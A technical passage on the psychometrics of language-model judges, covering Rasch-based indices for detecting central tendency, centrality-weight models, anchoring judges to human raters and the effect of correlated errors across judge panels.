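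Pooling the six benchmarks has the opposite effect because it mixes very different items, which widens the spread. The model panel's ICC was 0.944 on the pooled items but 0.573 on the summaries alone. The models were also worse than the humans at judging summaries, since the human panel reached 0.930 on the same ones. Part of that gap comes from averaging over twelve humans but only six models. Twelve such models would reach about 0.73 by the standard formula for panel size.

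### What a judge's scores show without reference labels

Without reference labels, a user can still count the values a judge uses and the ties it produces, and can see which of several judges scores the same answers most harshly. Rewording the prompt shows how much the scores depend on its phrasing. KR-20 describes the checklist rather than the judge. None of these checks shows how often the judge is right, or whether its errors make scores too high or too low.

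Two other label-free statistics are easy to mistake for accuracy. The dependability index compares how far answers lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores lie from it. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on a much longer checklist of the same kind. Zhu computed both for the judge and for an error-free scorer, with a pass mark of five points out of ten.

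| Statistic | Judge | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct pass or fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The judge did better than an error-free scorer on both label-free statistics. Zhu recommends also computing each statistic on the correct labels, when they are available, to show what a perfect judge would get on the same sample. Testing several judges on one sample removes differences in spread between samples, but a judge whose errors cluster can still get a higher coefficient than a more accurate one.

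Even a small set of answers of known quality can show whether a narrow band of scores comes from the sample. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate known correct and incorrect answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The correct answers averaged 3.91 and the incorrect ones 2.32. When the judges were also given the right answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The judges could therefore use the ends of the scale, and the gap was narrower without the right answer because they could not reliably identify which answers were correct.

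### Biases that the ends of the scale imitate

To look for bias without labels, researchers often have a judge score the same answers under two conditions and compare the averages. The limits of the scale can distort this comparison. In the earlier worked example on a scale from 0 to 4, one logit of extra severity lowered an average answer's score by 1.16 points and a good answer's by 0.54. Suppose a prompt change makes a judge one logit harsher on every answer, and one model writes average answers while another writes good ones. The first model's raw scores will fall more, so the judge will seem to have become biased against it, even though its severity increased equally for both models.

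Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in one group from the change in another, and it assumes that a one-point step means the same everywhere on the scale. Ordered categories do not guarantee this, as Yamauchi (2020) explains in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more scores does not help, because the distortion comes from treating the categories as evenly spaced.

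A limited scale can also produce what looks like a psychological effect. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses from −50 to +50, and their ratings changed more slowly as the amounts grew. The scale could produce the same pattern as diminishing sensitivity, because a maximum squeezes large values together. The researchers argue that the scale cannot be the whole cause, because it is symmetric and the models treated gains and losses differently. They suggest repeating the task on a wider or unlimited scale, but had not yet done so.

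*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026) found that earlier scores in the prompt lowered a judge's scores on average. The paper tested whether a ceiling could explain this drop. Scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, so random changes could look like a downward bias. If that were the cause, the drop should disappear for answers that normally score well below the maximum. Across 160 combinations of model and task, the drop shrank by about 0.21 points for each point of distance from the top (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41). But away from the ceiling, scores still fell by 0.23 points on average (0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling cannot account for all of the effect.

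## Detecting central tendency from a fitted Rasch model

The basic many-facet Rasch model describes each rater only by severity, so it cannot directly show central tendency, which is a rater's tendency to pull scores toward the middle. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard version also assumes all raters are equally consistent. To detect central tendency in a judge, an analyst therefore has to examine the model's residuals or fit a version with more parameters. Jin and Eckes tested three indices based on these approaches, along with the standard deviation of a rater's scores.

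### Four indices

Infit compares the size of a rater's residuals with the size the model predicts. It is the mean of the squared standardised residuals, with the predicted variance of each score as its weight. The weights cancel the division by the variance, which leaves:

infit = sum of squared residuals / sum of predicted variances

An infit of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts. A rater who keeps giving the middle score should be too predictable and have a lower infit, so analysts often suspect central tendency when infit is below 0.75 or 0.70.

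The residual–expected correlation also uses the sign of the residuals. A central rater overrates weak work and underrates strong work, so the residuals fall as the expected scores rise, and the correlation is negative. Raters with a correlation below −.30 are usually flagged.

To calculate the threshold standard deviation, the analyst refits the model with separate thresholds for each rater. A central rater gives the middle score to a wide range of work, which moves the lower thresholds down and the upper ones up. Suppose the thresholds on a scale from 0 to 4 are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for most raters and −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for one. A score of 2 is that rater's most likely score over a full logit of quality, compared with half a logit for the others, and the standard deviation of the thresholds is 1.12 instead of 0.56.

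A low standard deviation in a rater's raw scores suggests central tendency, and calculating it requires no model. Neither this standard deviation nor the model-based one has an accepted cut-off, so analysts compare raters with one another. For raw scores, this comparison is fair only if the raters scored similar work.

### A small example

Suppose five answers have qualities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the thresholds are the same as for most raters above. On a criterion of difficulty 0, a rater of severity 0 has expected scores of 0.30, 0.84, 2.00, 3.16 and 3.70. The table shows four invented judges. Each judge's scores add up to 10, the same as the expected total, so the basic model estimates the same severity for all four.

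| Judge | Scores | Infit | Residual–expected correlation | Raw standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.06 | +.46 | 1.41 |
| Central | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.01 | −.91 | 0.63 |
| Constant | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.32 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Erratic | 4, 0, 2, 0, 4 | 6.69 | −.59 | 1.79 |

The central judge's residuals are +0.70, +1.16, 0, −1.16 and −0.70. They fall as the expected scores rise, apart from a small increase at each end, so the correlation is strongly negative. With real raters, random variation keeps the correlation much further from −1, which is why the cutoff for flagging a rater is only −.30.

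Infit is misleading here. Only the accurate judge has an infit below 0.75, because its scores are closer to the expected ones than the model predicts. Infit makes the central judge look normal and the constant judge look erratic.

A negative correlation can indicate an erratic judge as well as a central one. The correlation is negative whenever a judge's scores rise by less than one point, on average, for each one-point rise in the expected score. This happens when the judge compresses the scores, but also when the scores have little to do with quality. The raw standard deviation separates the two cases, since it is low for the central judge and high for the erratic one. Jin and Eckes cite a 2015 simulation by Song and Wolfe in which the threshold standard deviation worked well for detecting centrality, and the correlation between a rater's scores and the examinees' estimated ability worked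 well for detecting inaccuracy.

A low raw standard deviation can also result from leniency, because a lenient judge's scores bunch at the top of the scale. If a judge of severity −2 scored the same five answers, the expected scores would have a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 1.30 for a judge of severity 0. The residual–expected correlation avoids this problem because the expected scores account for the judge's severity and the limits of the scale.

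### Simulated raters with known centrality

To find out which indices work, Jin and Eckes simulated scores from 25 raters whose central tendency they had set. Each rater had a severity and a centrality weight, which multiplied the thresholds and ranged from 0.17 for the most extreme rater to 3.69 for the most central. Two raters scored each performance on a five-category scale. Jin and Eckes then fitted models without the centrality weight and correlated each index with the true weights. The table shows the average correlations over 100 replications of each condition. Central raters should have a high threshold standard deviation and low values on the other three indices.

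| Examinees and criteria | Infit | Residual–expected correlation | Threshold standard deviation | Raw standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500; two criteria, at −0.25 and 0.25 | −.81 | −.87 | .83 | −.84 |
| 1,000; four criteria, from −0.75 to 0.75 | −.89 | −.95 | .98 | −.90 |
| 1,000; four criteria, at −1 and 1 | −.71 | −.98 | .98 | −.93 |
| 1,000; four criteria, at −1.5 and 1.5 | −.04 | −.98 | .98 | −.95 |
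| 1,000; four criteria, at −2 and 2 | .60 | −.98 | .98 | −.96 |

When the criteria were similar in difficulty, all four indices ranked the raters well. As the difficulties moved apart, infit's relationship with centrality first disappeared and then reversed, so that the most central raters tended to have the highest values. The other three indices did not deteriorate.

The threshold standard deviation performed almost perfectly partly because of how the raters were simulated. They differed in centrality only through a multiplier on their thresholds, and multiplying the thresholds by 2 doubles their standard deviation. The index was also less dependable with little data. In the smallest condition, where each rater gave only 80 scores, its correlation had a median of .90 but a mean of .83, because a few replications produced much lower correlations.

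The simulated raters also had no halo and no random error beyond what the model allows, though real judges may have both. A high correlation with the true weights shows that an index puts raters in the right order, but not that a cut-off such as −.30 flags the right ones. Jin and Eckes cite another 2015 simulation, by Wolfe and Song, that measured false alarms and missed cases. The residual–expected correlation had low rates of both and did better than infit and the threshold standard deviation.

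### Why infit changes direction

Myford and Wolfe suggested the explanation in 2004 with an invented example in which a rater scores one examinee on ten traits that differ widely in difficulty. If the rater gives every trait the same average score, the expected scores still vary with difficulty, so the residuals are large and infit rises above 1. A rater whose scores follow the difficulty of each trait has residuals near 0 and an infit near 0.

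The same thing happens with less drastic raters. The table covers the most central and the most extreme of the 25 raters, using the thresholds from the simulations and with severity set to 0. It gives the average squared residual divided by the predicted variance, which would be 1 for a rater who fits the model. Distance is the gap in logits between the quality of the work and the difficulty of the criterion.

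| Distance | Most central rater | Most extreme rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 0.69 |

At a distance of 0, the model predicts an average score of 2 with a lot of variation. The central rater's scores vary less than predicted, and the extreme rater's vary more. At a distance of 2, the model predicts a score near 4 with little variation. The extreme rater usually gives a 4, while the central rater most often gives a 3, which raises the central rater's infit a lot because the predicted variation is so small. Moving the criteria apart puts more of the work being scored far from the middle of the scale, and the central rater's infit is high there.

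In the simulations, the most central rater had thresholds 3.69 times as wide as normal. This rater's infit averaged 0.90 with criteria at −1 and 1, 1.17 in the intermediate condition, and 1.45 with criteria at −2 and 2. Flagging infit below 0.75 would usually have missed this rater, even with criteria at −1 and 1.

This also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2019, Wind and Jones found infit values of 0.35 to 0.48 for simulated central raters, while in 2000 Wolfe and colleagues had found values above 1. Jin and Eckes varied only the criteria, but a wide range of answer quality should have the same effect, because only the distance between an answer's quality and the criterion's difficulty matters.

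### A German speaking test

Jin and Eckes also applied the indices to TestDaF, a German language exam for international students applying to universities in Germany. Each of the 1,347 examinees had scores from two of the 31 raters on speaking tasks, three with a four-category scale and three with a three-category scale. Nobody knows how strong these raters' central tendency was, so the data can only show whether the indices agree with each other.

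On both scales, the residual–expected correlation, the threshold standard deviation and the raw standard deviation agreed moderately, with correlations of .38 to .71 in size and the expected signs. Infit agreed with the threshold standard deviation (−.68 and −.60) but did not correlate significantly with the other two.

If central tendency is a lasting habit, an index of it should also rank the raters similarly on the two scales. The correlation between raters' values on the two scales was .09 for infit, .36 for the residual–expected correlation, .57 for the threshold standard deviation and .76 for the raw standard deviation. The .76 may be inflated, because a rater who happened to receive a very mixed group of examinees would have widely spread scores on both scales. The .36 was statistically significant, but an index that changes this much between two parts of one examination gives only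 a rough indication of any single rater's central tendency.

### Rubrics that mix easy and hard criteria

Rubrics for language model judges often combine criteria that nearly every answer meets, such as being in the requested language, with others that few answers meet, such as offering an original argument. The hate speech questionnaire in Sachdeva and Boudol's study is another example. When they built a scale from the language models' answers alone, the questions about dehumanising people, violence and genocide were even further from the rest than on the human scale.

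On such a rubric, a model that always chose the middle answer could have a high infit, so an analyst would probably class it as erratic and might remove it from the panel for the wrong reason. A model that exaggerated every difference could have a low infit and appear to show central tendency.

With language models, the threshold standard deviation has a different problem because some thresholds can't be estimated well. A judge that never gives a 0 or a 1 provides no information about the thresholds for those scores, and a scale from 0 to 100 has a hundred thresholds. The residual–expected correlation is more practical because it needs only the output of the basic model. It also detects compression around any point on the scale. A judge that gives every answer 8 out of 10 appears lenient in the severity estimate, but its residuals still fall as the expected scores rise.

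### What studies of language models have used

Jiao and colleagues make the most explicit claim about central tendency in language models. They found no evident central tendency in their ten models but a minor one in the two human raters' overall scores. They treated infit below 0.7 as a sign of central tendency. The human raters had values of 0.58 and 0.60, and the lowest value among the models was 0.70, for OpenAI o1. With the looser cut-off of 0.5 that they also mention, none of the raters, human or model, would have shown central tendency.

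The standard deviations in their appendix point to a different conclusion. All twelve raters scored the same texts, so the spreads of their scores are comparable. For six raters, the table shows the standard deviation of the trait scores, averaged over the twelve combinations of task and trait. It also shows Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a rater's scores on different tasks and traits rank the students similarly.

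| Rater | Infit | Average standard deviation | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.69 | 0.85 | .87 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.73 | 0.96 | .94 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | .88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 1.13 | .94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | .91 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.21 | 0.84 | .72 |

The three raters with the narrowest spread were Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 and o1, but only o1 had a low infit. Gemini 2.0's scores were as bunched as o1's but much less consistent. Inconsistency raises infit, so it may have offset the effect of the narrow spread. Human rater 2 had the second-lowest infit in the table, with an ordinary spread and high consistency, which fits an accurate rater better than one who overuses the middle of the scale.

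For the overall scores, the human raters' standard deviations averaged 0.86 and 0.88, somewhat below the panel's average of 1.00, so these raters may have shown slight central tendency. Gemini 1.5 had the lowest average, 0.76, but its infit of 0.85 did not indicate central tendency.

The tasks and traits in this study differed little in average score, so infit probably did not reverse completely, but infit mixes spread with consistency. The standard deviations are also inconclusive, because each comes from only 30 students and nobody knows how much the students' writing really varied. The study is therefore equally weak evidence that the models were free of central tendency and that the human raters showed it.

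In *LLM Judges as Raters*, infit values on the Brazilian essays ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Sunkavalli attributes the low values to halo among the five competency scores, which each judge gave in a single reply, although by the usual flag the lowest would indicate severe central tendency. When six judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation between their residuals on different competencies fell from .31 to .16. A judge's infit may therefore depend on whether it gives all the scores in one reply. Sunkavalli tested for compression using the comparison with two independent human raters, which does not rely on infit.

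Other studies use infit only as a general filter. Cong and colleagues repeated their analysis without raters whose infit or outfit (the unweighted version) fell outside the range 0.5 to 1.5. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language models that assess second-language writing, used the same infit range to choose human raters. Of 80 raters, 12 stayed within it on all 11 aspects of writing. The most central rater in Jin and Eckes's simulations would usually have passed this filter, so the remaining human scores could still be compressed.

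Cong and colleagues had the residuals needed for a better test, but they averaged the absolute values, which removes the signs. A central judge's errors on very good and very bad summaries then look like any other errors. These summaries may appear hard to score only because some judges on the panel avoid the ends of the scale.

The remaining many-facet studies measured only the level of the scores. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) used random intercepts to compare human, machine and language model scoring. These capture how high or low a scorer tends to score, but not how widely the scores spread. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated thresholds for each question but not for each model.

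### Compression that the whole panel shares

Even the better indices compare a judge with the rest of the panel. If every judge's thresholds were twice as wide as they should be, the model would estimate one set of wide thresholds and leave no pattern in the residuals. Infit is also relative in practice. In Jiao and colleagues' analyses, the twelve raters' infit values average almost exactly 1 for both the overall and the trait scores, so some raters look too predictable partly because others are erratic.

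A panel of only language models is especially vulnerable to this problem, because similar training could give them all the same habit. Sachdeva and Boudol's anchoring to human values could help detect it if each model had its own thresholds, which could show whether it takes a more extreme comment to get the highest or lowest answer from a model than from people.

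## Models that give central tendency its own parameter

Indices calculated from a fitted Rasch model can show which judges pull scores toward the middle, but they don't correct the quality estimates. If one of these judges scores an excellent answer, the answer's estimated quality is still too close to the average. In 2018 Jin and Wang proposed a model that estimates each rater's central tendency and severity and adjusts the quality estimates for both.

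### A weight on the thresholds

The model multiplies the thresholds by a centrality weight, ω, which differs from rater to rater. Eckes and Jin write it for a scale that all criteria share:

ln( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − ωⱼτₖ

A weight above 1 moves a rater's thresholds apart, so each middle score covers a wider range of quality, while a weight below 1 moves them together, so a smaller change in quality takes the rater from one end of the scale to the other. If every weight is 1, the equation is the ordinary many-facet Rasch model.

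The earlier scale runs from 0 to 4, with thresholds at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 and with severity and difficulty at 0. On this scale, a rater with a weight of 1 has an expected score of 0.30 for an answer of quality −2 and 3.70 for an answer of quality 2. The most central rater in the simulations by Jin and Eckes had a weight of 3.69, which moves the thresholds to about −2.77, −0.92, 0.92 and 2.77 and the expected scores to 0.95 and 3.05. An analyst who assumed a weight of 1 would infer from an average score of 3.05 that the better answer's quality was about 0.87 instead of 2.

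With severity and difficulty at 0, the right side of the equation is θ − ωτ, which equals ω(θ/ω − τ). A judge with a weight of 3.69 therefore behaves as if it shrank every answer's distance from the middle to 27% of its original size and then applied the ordinary thresholds with 3.69 times the usual discrimination. The shrinkage brings the scores closer together, but the sharper discrimination keeps much of the information about which answer is better.

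The weight can also describe clustering away from the middle if the severity changes with it. A rater with a weight of 3.69 and a severity of −1.85 most often gives an average answer a 3, and is equally likely to give it a 2 or a 4. The severity then no longer measures leniency alone, so an analyst has to interpret the two numbers together.

### Where the information goes

Statisticians use the term information for how much can be learned about quality from a score. The standard error of a quality estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the scores. In the models with severity and ω, the information from one score equals the variance of the scores that an answer of a given quality would receive. This variance is also the rate at which the expected score rises with quality, so it is low when the expected score is near the top or bottom of the scale.

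The table compares four raters. The last has a weight of 1 but low discrimination, with a slope of 0.34 that multiplies the whole right side of the Rasch equation. That rater's information is the variance times the slope squared.

| Rater | Expected score at quality −2 | Expected score at quality 2 | Information at quality 0 | Information at quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ω = 1) | 0.30 | 3.70 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
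| Central (ω = 3.69) | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Extreme (ω = 0.17) | 0.18 | 3.82 | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| Weakly discriminating (slope 0.34) | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

For average answers, about 2.5 scores from the central rater give as much information as one from the ordinary rater. For answers more than about 1.5 logits from the middle, the central rater's scores are more informative. For example, the ordinary rater gives a 4 to three quarters of the answers of quality 2, so a 4 gives little information about how good an answer is. The central rater gives a 4 to only a quarter of them, which leaves room to separate them from even better answers.

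Centrality therefore moves information along the quality scale without reducing the total. Information summed over all levels of quality equals the total rise in the expected score, which is 4 points on this rating scale whatever the weight. For the weakly discriminating rater, whose slope is 0.34, the total is only 0.34 × 4, or 1.36. This rater is less informative than the ordinary one at every quality level within three logits of the middle, where nearly all the answers would lie if quality had a standard deviation of 1.

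The central and the weakly discriminating rater have the same average scores at both ends of the comparison, so a plot of average scores against quality would hardly separate them. Their scores for an answer of quality 2 look quite different:

| Rater | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | <0.1% | 1.0% | 18.7% | 54.9% | 25.5% |
| Weakly discriminating | 2.9% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 29.1% | 44.5% |

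Stretching the scores would correct most of the central rater's error, which is giving too many 3s. The other rater scatters scores over the whole scale, so stretching them would magnify the scatter as much as the differences in quality.

### Slopes and ideal ratings

Generalised many-facet models give each rater a slope of this kind. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* builds the slope from an item part and a rater part, and also gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can represent a rater who is both central and inconsistent. This requires more parameters. On a five-point scale, each rater has a slope and four thresholds, compared with only a severity and a weight in Jin and Wang's model.

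Hierarchical rater models divide the scoring into two stages. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, describe the standard version. In the first stage, a person's ability determines the ideal rating of a particular response, η, which is the score that an expert free of rater effects would give. In the second, a rater turns the ideal rating into an observed score k:

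probability of k ∝ exp( −(k − η − φ)² / 2ψ² )

Here φ is the rater's leniency in scale points and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. If the ideal rating is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a rater with a leniency of 0 and an inconsistency of 0.5 gives a 3 about 79% of the time and a 2 or a 4 about 11% of the time each.

The two stages keep extra raters from making an ability estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose twenty raters score one essay. A model that treats their scores as independent evidence about the writer will produce a very small standard error, although one essay is little evidence of how someone usually writes. In a hierarchical model, the extra raters only make the essay's ideal rating more certain. In simulations by Song and her co-authors, the hierarchical model estimated ability more accurately than a standard one, but they had generated the scores from the hierarchical model,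 which gave it an advantage.

The standard version has no term for central tendency; φ shifts scores by the same amount at every ideal rating. *A new item response theory model for rater centrality* (2022) adds one for centrality. In its simulations, leaving centrality out worsened the ability estimates and understated reliability.

### How far examinees moved

Eckes and Jin fitted the ordinary model and the model with ω to two sets of essays from the German university admissions test. The first set, which comes from the Council of Europe's guide, has 307 essays scored by 18 raters. The second has 206 essays scored by 12 raters.

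| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Range of centrality weights | 0.69 to 1.44 | 0.80 to 1.32 |
| Correlation between the two models' ability estimates | .997 | .996 |
| Average change in rank | 4.01 | 3.55 |
| Largest change in rank | 24 | 15 |

The model with ω fitted both sets better after a penalty for its extra parameters, slightly in the first and clearly in the second. Eckes and Jin argue that the changes in rank matter despite the high correlations. If a course admitted the top 20 of the 307 examinees, three of those admitted under the model with ω would lose their places under the ordinary model.

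Those three cases are real, but the estimates are too imprecise to show who deserved the places. Most examinees had six scores, from two raters on three criteria. With the thresholds Eckes and Jin estimated, six scores give a standard error of about 0.7 logits. The examinees spanned roughly 14 logits, so even if they were evenly spaced, one standard error would cover about 15 ranks. The average change of four ranks is much smaller. Unlike random error, though, that change depends on which raters an examinee happened to draw, and a model can remove it.

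The weights are also uncertain. The most central rater in the first set, with a weight of 1.44, was also the most lenient, averaging 4.52 on a scale that ends at 5. This rater seldom gave low scores, so the data contained little evidence about the lower thresholds. The weight has a standard error of 0.30, two to three times that of most other raters, and adding it to the model moved the rater's estimated severity from −2.17 to −3.08. With scores so near the ceiling, the model could not clearly separate this rater's central tendency from leniency.

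Larger effects are possible, since Eckes and Jin's scale had only four categories, which leaves raters little room to avoid the ends. They report that Jin and Wang found a fairly strong effect on the ranking of 1,198 examinees in Hong Kong who were rated on a six-category scale. Jin and Wang's simulations also suggest that including the weight is fairly safe, because it made little difference when raters did not differ in centrality, and leaving it out biased the estimates when they did.

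Examinees changed ranks in these data because different raters scored different essays. A strong writer scored by a central rater lost points compared with strong writers scored by other raters. Panels of language models usually have a simpler design, in which every judge scores every answer, and the weight ω then has almost no effect on the ranking. Whatever the value of ω, quality appears in the formula for the probability of a score only as kθ, the score times the quality. Once an analyst knows the judges' parameters, an answer's total score therefore contains all the information in the scores about its quality. Two answers with the same total get the same estimate, and a higher total always gives a higher estimate. Modelling ω would change the distances between answers and the position of a pass mark, but it would rank the answers in the same order as the plain sum.

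### Why only an anchor reveals shared compression

The data determine how central a judge is only relative to the rest of the panel. Only the product of ω and τ enters the model, so doubling every weight and halving every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Eckes and Jin had no expert rater to serve as a reference, so they set the average weight to 1, just as they set the average severity to 0. If every judge on a panel had a weight of 3.69, the analysis would report weights of 1 and thresholds 3.69 times as wide. A rubric that describes its middle levels broadly would also produce wide thresholds, so wide thresholds alone don't show that the whole panel is central.

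If the whole panel discriminates weakly, the compression appears in the quality estimates. Halving the slope for every judge gives ½(θ − δ − α − τ), which is the ordinary model with every quality, difficulty, severity and threshold half as large. The estimated qualities are half as far apart, and the residuals look normal. The graded response model that Choi and colleagues used to diagnose judges fixes the spread of quality in advance, so the same fault appears there as low discrimination. But answers that really are similar in quality would also lower the discrimination estimates.

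An anchor breaks the tie. In the model that Sachdeva and Boudol anchored to human answers, H marks the values fixed in advance:

ln( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θₙᴴ − δᵢᴴ − αⱼ − τₖ

The qualities can no longer shrink to fit the judges. This equation still gives all judges the same thresholds, so it measures each model's severity but not its centrality. A natural extension would fix the thresholds at their human values as well and add the weight:

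ln( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θₙᴴ − δᵢᴴ − αⱼ − ωⱼτₖᴴ

A weight of 3.69 would then mean that a judge is 3.69 times as central as the human raters, even if every other judge is equally central. Suppose the human scale puts two answers at −2 and 2, and all the judges average 0.95 and 3.05 on them. With human thresholds like those in the example, the expected averages would be 0.30 and 3.70. The judges' averages are closer together than that, which shows the compression they share.

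Random error in the human estimates that anchor this comparison would make the judges look more compressed than they are, so the anchored items need many human ratings, as Sachdeva and Boudol's reference comments had. The analysis also needs a term for each judge's slope. A judge that scores more consistently than people do has a slope above 1 on the human scale, and without that term its consistency could look like extremity. Any central tendency among the human raters also becomes part of the standard used to measure the judges.

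Adding human raters who use coarse scales may not solve every problem of this kind. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) examines how to estimate the correlation between a judge's errors and those of a human reference. When all the scores are ordered categories, the location and scale of the underlying variable can't be separated from the thresholds between categories, and each added reference introduces another unknown scale. The correlation can be estimated with at least three references that give finely graded scores.

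Agreement in ranking does not reveal compression that the language models share, either. The scale Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' answers alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did (correlation .916), even though it spaced the questions differently.

### A reliable panel that disagrees with people

Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries shows that a panel of language models can be internally consistent and still agree only weakly with people. The separation reliability, which is the share of variance in the quality estimates that is not measurement error, was .948 for the 17 language models and .859 for the eight human raters. But the two sets of estimates correlated at only .37.

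The higher reliability comes mostly from the size of the panel. By the standard formula for adding raters, 17 humans like these eight would have reached about .93. Measurement error explains very little of the disagreement, because two sets of estimates with these reliabilities could correlate as highly as .90.

The choice of human raters mattered more than the size of the models. When Cong and colleagues kept only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose from .37 to .41. When they also dropped the five crowd workers from the panel of eight humans, leaving three experts, it rose to .69. Much of the judges' apparent failure therefore came from disagreement between the crowd workers and everyone else. At .69, the two rankings still share only about half of their variance.

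Neither figure measures compression, because the study's model had no centrality weight and a correlation does not depend on the spread of the estimates. The study concerns errors that the judges share, which also end up in a rating model's estimates of quality.

### Errors that judges share

A rating model assumes that judges' remaining errors are independent of one another once an answer's quality is accounted for. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their decisions were compared with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators.

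The judges' errors had an average correlation of .391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × .391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

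*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker form of the same problem in comparisons of two answers. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of .206 and together provided as much information as 3.51 independent judges. Model family, prompt style or training seed did not simply account for the shared errors, so choosing judges from different companies offers limited protection against them.

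Both studies used categorical verdicts, so their results may not hold for numerical scores. If judges do share errors when they give numerical scores, a rating model that counts those errors as quality will overstate how well the scores measure it. Suppose quality and an error shared by all judges each have a variance of 1, and each judge adds a private error with a variance of 4. The averages of 17 judges would have a reliability of .89, but their correlation with true quality would be only .67. Adding more judges would bring the reliability closer to 1, but the correlation would never exceed .71.

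Better statistical methods recover little of the loss. Kohli found that weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each one's pattern of errors closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. A hierarchical rater model doesn't help either, because it treats whatever the raters agree on as the ideal rating. A centrality weight corrects how a judge spreads its scores, but it doesn't change which answers the judge overrates.

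### The nearest thing to ω for language models

No published study appears to have fitted a centrality weight to language model judges. Cong and colleagues, Sachdeva and Boudol, and *LLM Judges as Raters* use many-facet models that estimate severity but include no centrality weight. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* uses ω for the balance between pairwise and numerical data, not for a centrality weight.

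The closest approach is *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), which combines the scores of several judges. It fits a graded response model in which each judge has its own discrimination and its own thresholds, and Ahn says the thresholds capture leniency and range compression. Dividing a judge's threshold for a score by its discrimination gives the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving that score or a higher one. The further apart these points are, compared with those of the other judges, the stronger the judge's central tendency. The comparison works only within the panel, because the model fixes the mean and spread of quality and uses no human anchor.

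Ahn tested the method by measuring the rank correlation between its combined scores and human ratings. With a panel of five deliberately varied judges, the average correlation was .556 on news summaries (compared with .521 for the plain average of the judges' scores), .705 on dialogue replies (compared with .672) and .426 on translations (compared with .416). Averaged over 30 randomly drawn panels, the gain over the plain average was between zero and .010, depending on the task and the number of items. On 60 further panels, the gain tended to be larger where agreement among the judges was more uneven, so giving some judges more weight than others seems to help mainly when they differ a lot in quality. These results do not show what modelling compression contributed, because rank correlation does not measure the spread of scores and the method also changes how much influence each judge has.

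Its discrimination estimates depend on how much the judges agree with each other. Ahn found that judges with higher estimates also agreed more with humans, but this may not hold for every panel. If most judges share a bias, a judge without it will agree with them less and lose influence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which also gives each judge a discrimination parameter, therefore describes the quantity it estimates as a preference shared by the panel and uses the true labels only to check the results.

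### Whether to add parameters at all

Researchers disagree about what to do when judges do not fit the ordinary Rasch model. In the Rasch tradition, the data must fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, and that an analyst should not remove it by changing the model. On this view, a judge that avoids the ends of the scale is a fault in the instrument, and the remedy is to reword the rubric, merge categories or replace the judge. In item response theory more broadly, the model is a description of the data, and analysts add parameters where it fits poorly. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* takes this view, arguing that it may be unrealistic to assume that raters are equally consistent and items equally discriminating.

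The Rasch side's main argument for equal slopes is that they make comparisons between raters fair, because the stricter rater is then stricter at every level of quality. Suppose instead that two raters pass or fail answers with the same threshold of 0 but with slopes of 1 and 0.34. The first passes 88% of answers of quality 2 and the second 66%. At quality −2 they pass 12% and 34%. The second rater is harsher on good work and more lenient on weak work, so which of them is stricter overall depends on the answers in the sample.

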